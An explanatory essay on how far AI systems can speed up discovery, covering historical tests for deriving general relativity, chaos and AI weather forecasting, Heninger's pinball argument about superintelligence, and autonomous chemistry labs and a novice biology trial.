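Three high-definition frames of a falling apple contain about 150 million bits, far more than it takes to write down Einstein's equations, but nearly all of those bits describe the apple's skin, the light and the background. At 30 frames per second, the apple falls 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. If each pixel covers a millimetre, that is 11 pixels, enough to estimate the acceleration to within about 10%.

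The relativistic correction at the Earth's surface is of the order of

*GM*/(*rc*²) ≈ 7 × 10^−10,

or 7 parts in 10 billion. Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. The correction changes the 1.1 centimetres by about 8 × 10^−12 metres, less than a tenth of the width of an atom. A pixel would have to be about a hundred million times smaller to register it.

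Even that camera would not reveal general relativity. Someone who sees only the apple has to estimate the strength of gravity from its fall, so the relativistic correction would look like a slightly different strength. The part of the correction that depends on the apple's speed would be harder to explain this way, but at 65 centimetres per second it is only around 10^−17. The blade of grass doesn't help either, because Newtonian gravity and general relativity predict the same balance between its weight and stiffness to any precision a camera could reach.

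### Mercury's orbit and its rival explanations

General relativity does make a visible difference to the orbit of Mercury. The same ratio, calculated with the Sun's mass and Mercury's distance from it, is only about 40 times larger than for the apple, but the effect accumulates. Mercury moves in an ellipse, and the theory predicts that the ellipse turns by an extra

6π*GM*/(*a*(1 − *e*²)*c*²) ≈ 5 × 10^−7 radians

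on each orbit, where *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *e* measures how elongated it is. Mercury circles the Sun 415 times in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century, about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found most of this discrepancy in 1859, using observations that went back more than 150 years.

The discrepancy did not reveal its own cause. Philosophers call this kind of data constraint underdetermination, because several theories fit the same observations.

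| Explanation | What it changes | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan, an unseen planet | Adds a mass inside Mercury's orbit | Astronomers searched for it during eclipses and never found it |
| Asaph Hall's modified law (1894) | Gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2 | It gives the wrong orbit for the Moon |
| General relativity (1915) | Replaces the force with curved spacetime, and leaves no number to adjust | Starlight bends near the Sun by the predicted amount, as astronomers found in 1919 |

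Le Verrier's guess that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit was sensible, because he had correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. More than one theory of gravity could also agree with special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. In 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published one that was simpler than Einstein's theory of gravity. It predicted that starlight would not bend and that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction.

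Mercury's orbit also helped Einstein reject his own mistakes. He wrote to a friend in December 1907 that he hoped to explain the anomaly. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) describes how Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations by 1913 but discarded them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. The theory they published instead gives only 18 arcseconds for Mercury. In November 1915, Einstein returned to his earlier approach, and on the 18th he announced that it correctly accounted for Mercury's orbit. He had reached the theory mostly by reasoning, but he checked it against an old observation.

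### Hassabis's 1911 test

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, reports that in early 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a test for artificial general intelligence. An AI system would receive all human knowledge from before 1911 and would have to produce general relativity by itself. People could check its answer against the known theory without waiting for an experiment.

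The cutoff year strongly affects what the test measures. In 1901, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published the calculus that Einstein later needed for curved spaces. Einstein published the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region, in 1907, and Hermann Minkowski combined space and time into a single geometry in 1908. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would start with most of the ideas behind general relativity, but it would still have to combine them and find the field equations, which took Einstein years. With a cutoff of 1900, the system would also have to discover special relativity and the equivalence principle.

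Michael Hla attempted something close to this harder version in a 2026 project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a language model with 3.3 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then described the results of later experiments to it. Some of its answers were partly right, including suggestions that light comes in definite amounts of energy and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

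These answers are weak evidence of discovery. Some prompts led the model towards the right idea, and a prompt that describes a man in a closed box who cannot tell gravity from acceleration already contains most of the equivalence principle. Part of the training signal also came from a modern language model trained on twentieth-century physics, which could have passed on hints by rewarding answers that resembled that physics. Hla doubts that his model can reason meaningfully.

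Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026, is a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. It cannot be used for the relativity test, because its training data include fifteen years of writing about the theory. Its developers used it to study how well a model handles things invented after its cutoff, such as computer programming. After seeing a few examples of Python code, Talkie could write some very simple programs, mostly single lines or small changes to the examples. Its output also included some details of the Second World War, so the filters must have missed some later text. Even a small leak like this could invalidate a relativity test.

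| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10^20 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2023 | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 4 × 10^25 |

The last column uses the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. By this estimate, Hla's model was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for Llama 3.1, which is no longer a leading model.

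### What a small model's failure can show

When a small model fails to find general relativity, the cause could be missing information in the old texts, a lack of ability in the model, or the way the experimenter trained and prompted it. The failure alone doesn't show which. Einstein's success suggests that the published information was enough for him, though he also had a lifetime of experience of the physical world.

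As a control, researchers could train a second model of the same size on modern text that includes textbooks on relativity. If this model can't calculate Mercury's orbit either, the first model's failure isn't evidence about its ability to make discoveries, because a model of that size can't handle the theory even after reading about it. Talkie's developers trained a modern twin for their own comparisons. Researchers could also set easier problems from the same period, such as deriving the consequences of a new experiment, and test whether larger models solve more of them. If a model did well on these but never came close to general relativity, its size would be a less convincing explanation for the failure.

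This may never be possible at the scale of today's models. Talkie's developers estimate that they could gather over a trillion tokens of historical text, far less than the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.1. Modern models could write more training text in an old style, but that text might contain modern physics.

A success would be more informative than a failure, if nobody could trace it to a leak or a hint. Even one such derivation would show that a system without a body can get from the old texts to the theory. The experimenters would also have to publish the failed attempts, because one success would not show how often the system produces wrong theories with equal confidence.

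### Tests that separate recall from reasoning

Today's leading models were trained on thousands of accounts of general relativity, so asking them to derive it mostly tests recall. One way around this is to disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment on reinterpretation, where a new theory explains the same results with fewer assumptions. Special relativity, for instance, reproduces the predictions of Hendrik Lorentz's theory without his undetectable ether. An open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters was given pairs of theories and had to pick out the reinterpretation, a task on which guessing would score 50%. The theories had their usual names in some trials, and in others the researchers replaced every identifier.

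| Case | Original names | Renamed | Renamed, without statistics on fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity and Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals and twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy and grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that in these cases the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the theories. They attribute the exception, relativity, to the formula (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable even if its symbols are renamed.

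The invented cases make this conclusion less secure. The model can't have read about them before, yet its accuracy on them also collapsed after the renaming. Ordinary words may simply help a model understand what a theory is about. The experiment also used only 60 trials per condition, and the model had to recognise a better theory, which is easier than inventing one. The researchers don't claim that the result extends beyond these five cases.

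Zhang avoided familiar physics by describing worlds with different laws. In one, force is proportional to velocity (*F* = *mv*) instead of acceleration, so a block reaches full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends. A model read twelve observations in everyday language, but not the law, and had to propose rules that explained them. In fresh sessions, it then made the rules precise, used them to predict what would happen in new situations and checked its work for mistakes. Zhang forbade modern terms such as "mass" and "acceleration", even in a sentence denying that they applied.

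Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts, and 6 of the 15 met a strict standard. GPT-5.5 found correct rules and made correct predictions all five times, but failed three times because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. If we ignore how the rules were organised, 9 of the 15 attempts succeeded. Gemini usually fell back on *F* = *ma*.

The second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because that is its nature. Again, 6 of 15 attempts passed. This world is historical rather than invented, and the models' training data certainly covered it, though mostly in texts explaining why it is wrong.

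No attempt passed in the third world, where every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second. A weight on a spring that starts with a swing of 10 centimetres has a swing of 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. In 60 numerical predictions, the models always got the direction of change right but got the amount wrong 23 times. Their most common mistake was to assume that energy was the quantity that shrank by 1% per second. Because a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, this would leave a swing of 6.1 centimetres.

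The models often worked out *F* = *mv* from observations alone, which suggests that they can do more than repeat what they have read. They also showed a strong tendency to return to familiar physics, which is a handicap for anyone trying to replace it. They were poor at noticing when they did this, and in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained a mistake, the model's own review reported none. But Zhang's task was much easier than Einstein's, because a person had chosen a dozen relevant observations and knew that a short set of rules would explain them.

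### Did Einstein's idea require a body?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a lack of bodily experience stops language models from making discoveries like Einstein's. He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Induction finds a general rule in many observations, deduction derives consequences from a rule, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks current models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. He concedes that a model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions.

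In Zahavy's view, neither skill could have produced those assumptions. Newton's theory fitted almost everything, so a system that learns by reducing prediction errors would have had little to reduce. Einstein imagined how it would feel to fall from a roof, or to stand in a box accelerating through space. Because the imagined sensation matched his memory of gravity, he concluded that acceleration and gravity were the same. Zahavy calls this embodied simulation and proposes that AI systems could do something similar in interactive simulated worlds, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift.

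The first part of the argument is right about systems that only fit data. But a conflict with another theory, like an error in prediction, can be a sign that a theory needs replacing. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. Zahavy agrees that an AI could find contradictions of this kind by searching the literature.

The inference from an imagined sensation to the need for a body is weaker. Physicists had already found that different materials fall with the same acceleration to about one part in a billion. If every nearby object satisfies d²*x*/d*t*² = −*g*, then the substitution *x*′ = *x* + ½*gt*² gives d²*x*′/d*t*² = 0 for all of them, so gravity disappears for an observer who falls along with them. Anyone who knows some calculus can see this without imagining a fall. The difficult part was deciding that this fact was a fundamental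 principle. Having a body can't explain that decision, because everybody has felt gravity and almost nobody drew Einstein's conclusion.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two other replies. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the theory does not depend on the lift, although quantum field theory did not exist in 1911. Farmer accepts that most scientific abduction may need a body, but makes an exception for recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. The equivalence principle may be an example, since it equates the mass that resists acceleration with the mass that gravity pulls on.

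Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in amounts *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* a constant. They say Planck was reacting to classical physics' absurd prediction that a hot object should radiate infinite energy, and that no bodily experience was involved. The claim about bodily experience is convincing, but the account of Planck's motive is doubtful. He was mainly trying to explain a formula he had just fitted to new measurements from Berlin, and the infinite energy became a famous problem only later.

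They conclude that a system abandons a theory only when being wrong physically harms it, and that a language model with fixed weights never suffers such harm. Planck's example does not support this, because a wrong formula for radiation did him no physical harm. A program that rejects failed hypotheses can also force an AI system to revise them without such harm.

Nobody has yet compared a text-only system with one trained in simulated worlds on a discovery of this kind, so the claim that concepts like Einstein's need a body is still a conjecture. That claim does not cover skill with laboratory equipment.

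### Choosing which ideas to pursue

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) explain the gap differently. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AI systems have contributed to the first two, but according to the paper none has yet produced a successful discovery in the third, which includes general relativity. They see no fundamental limit on machine creativity and cite AI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture as evidence.

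New ideas are easy to produce, they argue, but it is hard to judge which ones deserve years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they decide, so a model has little text to learn from. Training also pushes language models towards answers that most experts would find plausible, whereas a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts at first. Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years, including two with the wrong equations.

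One of their proposals is to train a single model on many kinds of physical measurement. If a model had to predict both the paths of planets and the bending of starlight, the easiest solution to learn might be one theory that covers both, but the model might instead learn two separate sets of shortcuts. Zahavy cites work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who found that models can fit their data well without learning the underlying law. Another proposal is to let AI systems put forward temporary axioms, derive their consequences with algebra software and discard the axioms that lead to contradictions.

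Particle physics provides some encouragement for this second approach. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight episodes in which physicists introduced a new concept into the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. In four of them, a mathematical argument came first and the experiment followed years later. For example, physicists proposed the charm quark because it would cancel certain unwanted reactions in their equations, and experimenters found it in 1974. The argument still depended on existing measurements, which had shown that those reactions were extremely rare.

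There may be much less evidence to guide a theory of quantum gravity. Shalyt and colleagues consider whether AI has not produced the next general relativity because the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test, in which case people may not find them either. They suggest testing AI systems on artificial worlds with hidden laws, as well as on historical tests like Hassabis's. If the systems passed these tests but still made no comparable progress on real open problems, the difficulty of the remaining physics would probably be part of the reason.

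## Weather forecasts: when measurement precision sets the limit

Physicists have known the main laws of the weather for over a century. They are equations for the movement of air, heat and water vapour, and a computer can step them forward from any starting state. But nobody can measure the starting state exactly. Just as the observations of Mercury's orbit fitted several theories, weather observations fit a vast number of possible starting states, which lead to quite different weather within a couple of weeks. The weather is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its state grow exponentially.

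### Why better measurements buy so little time

Suppose a forecast starts with an error *e*₀, and errors double every *T* days. After *t* days the error is *e*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*). If the forecast stays useful until the error reaches *E*, its horizon is

*H* = *T* · log₂(*E*/*e*₀).

If the starting error is 0.1 degrees, the tolerated error is 3.2 degrees and the error doubles every two days, the forecast horizon is 2 · log₂ 32, or 10 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise add 2 · log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days. A 100-day forecast would need measurements about 35 trillion times more precise than the original ones.

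The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory behind this loss of predictability does not show how fast it happens. Because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change, meteorologists commonly run a model twice from slightly different states and measure how quickly the runs separate (Lorenz 1982). In 1966, Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model doubled in five days, and the familiar two-week limit comes from extrapolating that result. In newer models, errors usually double faster but start much smaller. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics from about 10 days to about 15.

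### Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit

According to the formula, the horizon can grow without limit, though slowly. But Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids that follow exact laws may be "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems", because any error, however small, ruins the forecast by a fixed time. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives the two conditions for this, that errors spread from small scales to larger ones and that they double faster at smaller scales.

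A rough calculation shows how this produces a fixed limit. An eddy of size *L* disturbs its surroundings in about the time it takes to turn over, and in ordinary three-dimensional turbulence this time is proportional to *L*^(2/3). Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. Suppose errors take five days to spread from features 5,000 kilometres across to features twice that size. They then take 3.1 days to get from 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, 2 days for the step before that, and so on. Each time observers halve the size of the smallest feature they can measure, they gain one more term of the sum

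5 + 3.1 + 2 + 1.25 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Even infinitely fine measurements would not extend forecasts beyond 13.5 days. Once measurements capture everything down to ten kilometres, halving that scale to five kilometres extends the forecast by little more than an hour.

 The starting figure of five days is only an illustration, but Lorenz's own model gave a similar limit of slightly over two weeks.

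In his talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, Lorenz worried less about butterflies than about thunderstorms that pass undetected between weather stations. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), the physicist Tim Palmer says he thinks the fixed forecast horizon is real. *The real butterfly effect*, a 2014 review, argues that Lorenz used "butterfly effect" to mean this horizon, not ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

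Nobody has proved that the atmosphere behaves this way, though Palmer replies to his critics in *Butterfly effects* that it hasn't been disproved either. The sum converges only if small eddies turn over much faster than large ones. Aircraft measurements fit this at scales below a few hundred kilometres, but at larger scales the turnover time hardly depends on eddy size. The main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with the energy pattern of three-dimensional turbulence.

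Viscosity also complicates the argument, because it smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size the doubling time stops shrinking and the first formula applies again, with a doubling time of less than a second. A thousandfold improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by a few seconds.

Durran and Gingrich (2014) doubt that butterflies matter in practice. In their version of Lorenz's model, an error of a given absolute size degrades the forecast about equally whatever scale it starts at. Large-scale winds carry far more energy than small eddies, so a tiny percentage error in measuring them affects the forecast far more than a butterfly does.

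### AI weather models

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, are neural networks that take the state of the global atmosphere and predict its state 6 or 24 hours later. Feeding the output back in produces a longer forecast. Both networks learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that this advantage holds for forecasts up to 10 days ahead, and that the AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.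 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking extremes.

An earlier estimate had put the data needed for this kind of forecasting at 10^30 years of observations, assuming that forecasters would find a past day that closely matched today and copy what happened next. The networks learn a general rule instead, and about 40 years of observations were enough. But they mostly still start from a conventional estimate of the current weather, so they reduce computation and model errors without improving the measurements of the atmosphere.

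### Testing the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to look for starting states that give good forecasts beyond two weeks. They kept the model fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the starting state, reducing the error between GraphCast's forecast and the actual weather. They began with two-day forecasts and lengthened them in steps of three days.

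They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, a year not in GraphCast's training data. The average error after ten days fell by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and optimised forecasts of up to 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a standard measure, and some skill was detectable until day 33. The adjustments to the starting state were about as large as its normal uncertainty.

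Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should produce a useful forecast for a month. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

But Vonich and Hakim found these starting states with hindsight. They could adjust 10.8 million numbers, and GraphCast is chaotic, with small differences in its starting state doubling in about a day. Anyone who knows how the weather turned out can use that sensitivity to steer the model towards that outcome. This isn't simple memorisation, since a month of weather contains about 60 times as many numbers as the starting state. Still, as the two acknowledge, a forecaster can't use a starting state that can be identified only afterwards. The adjusted states also helped Pangu-Weather much less, cutting its error on day four by 21%, compared with 62% for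 GraphCast.

### Do AI models damp small errors?

Another objection is that AI models may lack the process that limits real forecasts. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather slightly different starting states and found that the differences between its forecasts lacked the rapid early growth seen in physics-based models. Chen and colleagues used a single starting date to look for this growth in four newer models that produce many forecasts at once. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models began with their forecasts as far apart as they could get. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM, had room for rapid growth, and it showed none.

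Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing error growth to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on one of Lorenz's toy models of the atmosphere, which has 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. An identical network trained on the full data showed very rapid error growth, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

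Versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps fit the same pattern. The 24-hour version has no butterfly effect and stays useful for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version shows something like a butterfly effect and stays useful for only 2 days. The 1-hour version also needs 24 steps to forecast each day, so its own accumulated errors may explain part of the shorter range.

The researchers also trained a network to predict past weather from present weather, and its predictions were useful up to 6.5 days back. Physical equations fail almost immediately when run backwards, because reversing friction and mixing makes small errors grow very quickly, so the networks have evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

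Vonich and Hakim answered this objection by saying that they had checked their forecasts against real weather, so the missing growth might matter little for large scales. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens that answer. They kept the starting state fixed for 36 dates and adjusted GraphCast itself, fitting a separate correction to each date.

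| What they adjusted | Adjustable numbers | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 10.8 million | 79% |
| Model, with one correction for the whole forecast | 180,000 | 76% |
| Both | 11 million | 80% |
| Model, with a new correction each day | 1.8 million | 87% |

Changing 1,536 numbers in the model cut the error on day ten by 71%. Since changes to the model work about as well as changes to the starting state, a better forecast doesn't show that the new starting state is more accurate. When the researchers accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather, the new state alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day forecasts mean the natural limit is longer. The two-week limit remains unproven, but these experiments have not disproved it.

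### Heninger's pinball argument

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses chaos to argue that even a superintelligence would face limits. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three disks, each with a radius of *R* = 2 centimetres and separated by gaps of *L* = 5 centimetres.

Suppose two possible paths of the ball are a small distance *d* apart. They hit the curved disk at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions, at least *d*/*R* apart in angle. Reflection doubles the difference to 2*d*/*R*, so by the time the ball has crossed the gap, the paths are at least

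(2*L*/*R*) · *d* = 5*d*

apart. An uncertainty the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 5^12 · 10^−10 metres after 12 bounces. That is 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. A launch accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows about three bounces, and a million times more precision adds only nine.

The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics allows the position of an 80-gram steel ball to be measured to within about 10^−17 metres. Heninger puts the limit at the size of an atom, which is about ten million times coarser. The extra precision extends the prediction by only about ten bounces.

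In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that unlimited thinking does not bring unlimited skill at prediction. They suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate and brains harder to simulate. They leave this open because single neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others, and nobody knows how far such effects spread through a whole brain.

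### Predicting averages and steering the ball

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. For example, January in London will probably be colder than July, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular day ten years from now. Statistical predictions can also fail if the system has several long-term patterns and its starting state determines which one it follows, or if the pattern itself changes unpredictably.

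Critics object more strongly to Heninger's claim that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. He notes in his essay that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. Fusion reactors, for example, confine chaotic plasma with quick, fairly simple control systems. Others point out that a player could install more flippers or drag the ball around with a magnet.

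Heninger's numbers show that feedback greatly reduces the precision needed to control the ball. Suppose a robot measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudges it back on course. The error grows to roughly half a millimetre before the next correction. The robot can keep this up indefinitely, even though its measurements are a million times less precise than the launch that allowed 12 bounces.

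The weather is much harder to steer. A small push could in principle divert a storm a week later, but choosing the right push requires accurately forecasting where each one would lead. Waiting until the storm is close makes the forecast easier but requires a far stronger push. Reducing the damage a storm can do may be more practical, for instance by no longer subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts. A reply to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly argues that a capable AI system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

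*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if chaos ruled out effective planning, it would rule it out for people too. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than we do, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding. Heninger's calculation rules out a reliable forecast of the ball's thirtieth bounce from the launch alone, but it does not address how many of those regularities people have found.

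## Materials and medicines: when the test takes place in the physical world

Nobody can test a new material or medicine until someone has made it. Computers now generate candidates much faster than people can make and test them, so more of the delay comes from physical work. Robots can do some of this work, but they can't make a powder react faster in the furnace or make a disease run its course sooner.

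### From predicted compound to powder

Computers can estimate the energy of a crystal from the arrangement of its atoms. If no mixture of other known compounds with the same elements has lower energy, the crystal should be stable. Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database, have predicted large numbers of stable compounds this way, but the calculations don't show how to make them.

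The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tries to make such compounds without human help. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe the process:

1. Software chooses a compound that should be stable.
2. A model trained on published recipes suggests starting powders and a temperature, based on similar materials.
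3. Robots weigh the powders, mix them and heat them in a furnace.
4. An instrument fires X-rays at the product. Each crystal structure scatters them in its own pattern of peaks, so software can estimate how much of the powder is the intended compound.
5. If it is less than half, an algorithm uses the results so far to suggest another recipe.

The original abstract, which the literature index QxMD still carries, claimed that the lab made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days. The lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and a little over a third of them worked.

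Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues examined all the claimed successes and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the software often fitted the X-ray patterns badly. They also thought about two-thirds of the products were probably known materials whose atoms are less ordered than predicted. For example, a calculation may place two metals at alternating positions in a crystal, while in the real powder they are scattered at random over the same positions. The ordered version would be new, but chemists may have made the disordered one decades ago. Their X-ray patterns can be very similar, except that the ordered crystal produces extra peaks, which are often weak.

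*Nature* has since corrected the paper and removed the word "novel" from its title. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge the concerns about the identification of the structures and the claims of novelty. They explain that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also report that a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive.

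The robots did make most of the intended powders, at least according to the team's own re-analysis. The weak point was verification, because software that checks only whether a diffraction pattern is compatible with the target can miss a more ordinary explanation that an experienced crystallographer would have looked for.

### Autonomous laboratories in 2026

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Running day and night accounts for only a factor of about four, since a week has 168 hours and a typical working week has 40. The rest presumably comes from handling many samples at once and analysing them automatically.

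Running experiments in parallel saves less time when each one depends on the result of the last. If a reaction takes eight hours, a lab with a hundred furnaces can try a hundred recipes in that time, but ten rounds that each build on the previous round's results still take at least 80 hours.

The work also stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out. The A-Lab then alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button. *Nature*'s *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) explains that robots in most such laboratories don't check whether their movements succeeded. The LIRA module adds a camera and a vision-language model, which can interpret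 images, so that the robot can detect a misplaced vial and adjust.

A project by Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one shows that planning experiments can be much faster than running them. Inc. Russia reports that the companies' AI systems looked for a way to form carbon–carbon bonds by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule, with all the steps in one vessel. The systems planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and a robotic laboratory carried them out. Most of the reactions failed. Chemists found that some starting materials were incompatible and helped the systems change the conditions. After 31 days, the project had produced 52 compounds. Two large commercial catalogues had no exact match for 39 of them, though a compound missing from a catalogue may still be known to chemists.

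Most successes so far are in chemistry, where a robot can repeat the same few operations on different ingredients. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (June 2026) describes a laboratory that searches through hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself. The University of Liverpool's *Meet the indefatigable mobile robotic process chemist!* describes a robot that moves between instruments to develop chemical processes at larger scale, a laborious late stage of making drugs and pesticides.

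Biology is harder to automate than chemistry. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the experiments robots can do are still mostly in chemistry and that work with animals is much harder. Cost is another obstacle. Carnegie Mellon University planned a laboratory, with $50 million of equipment, that researchers could control remotely through code. Scientific American reports that even this design relied on a mix of people and robots.

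### Tacit skill

Some laboratory work depends on skill that is hard to put into words, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded using published descriptions alone, and that those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

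AI-written instructions have the same weakness. In Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), the computational biologist Ross King says that AI-generated protocols are usually not very good and are more like recipes. Someone who has never made a soufflé may follow the recipe exactly and still have it collapse.

Language models do well on written questions about laboratory work. Buntz (2025) reports in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* that Claude scored 0.83 on a test of understanding protocols, compared with 0.79 for people. But such a test doesn't show whether the model can help someone with no laboratory experience.

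A randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), addressed that question directly. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard biology tasks, such as growing cells. One group could use leading language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks.

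| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped quite a lot or done slight harm. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

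The trial supports the view that written advice is a poor substitute for practice, but it doesn't show that the missing skill can never be put into words. Perhaps the novices asked the wrong questions, or the models of mid-2025 gave poor answers. Newer models might do better, especially if they could watch through a camera and point out mistakes. The result is also weak evidence of what an AI system could achieve with trained technicians, who already have the skill. And some hands-on problems can be solved remotely, as when students repair the A-Lab from bed.

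### From a target to an approved medicine

Developing a drug usually starts with a target, typically a protein that seems to play a role in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then improve it until it is potent, reaches the right part of the body and seems safe in animals. Trials in people can begin only after these steps.

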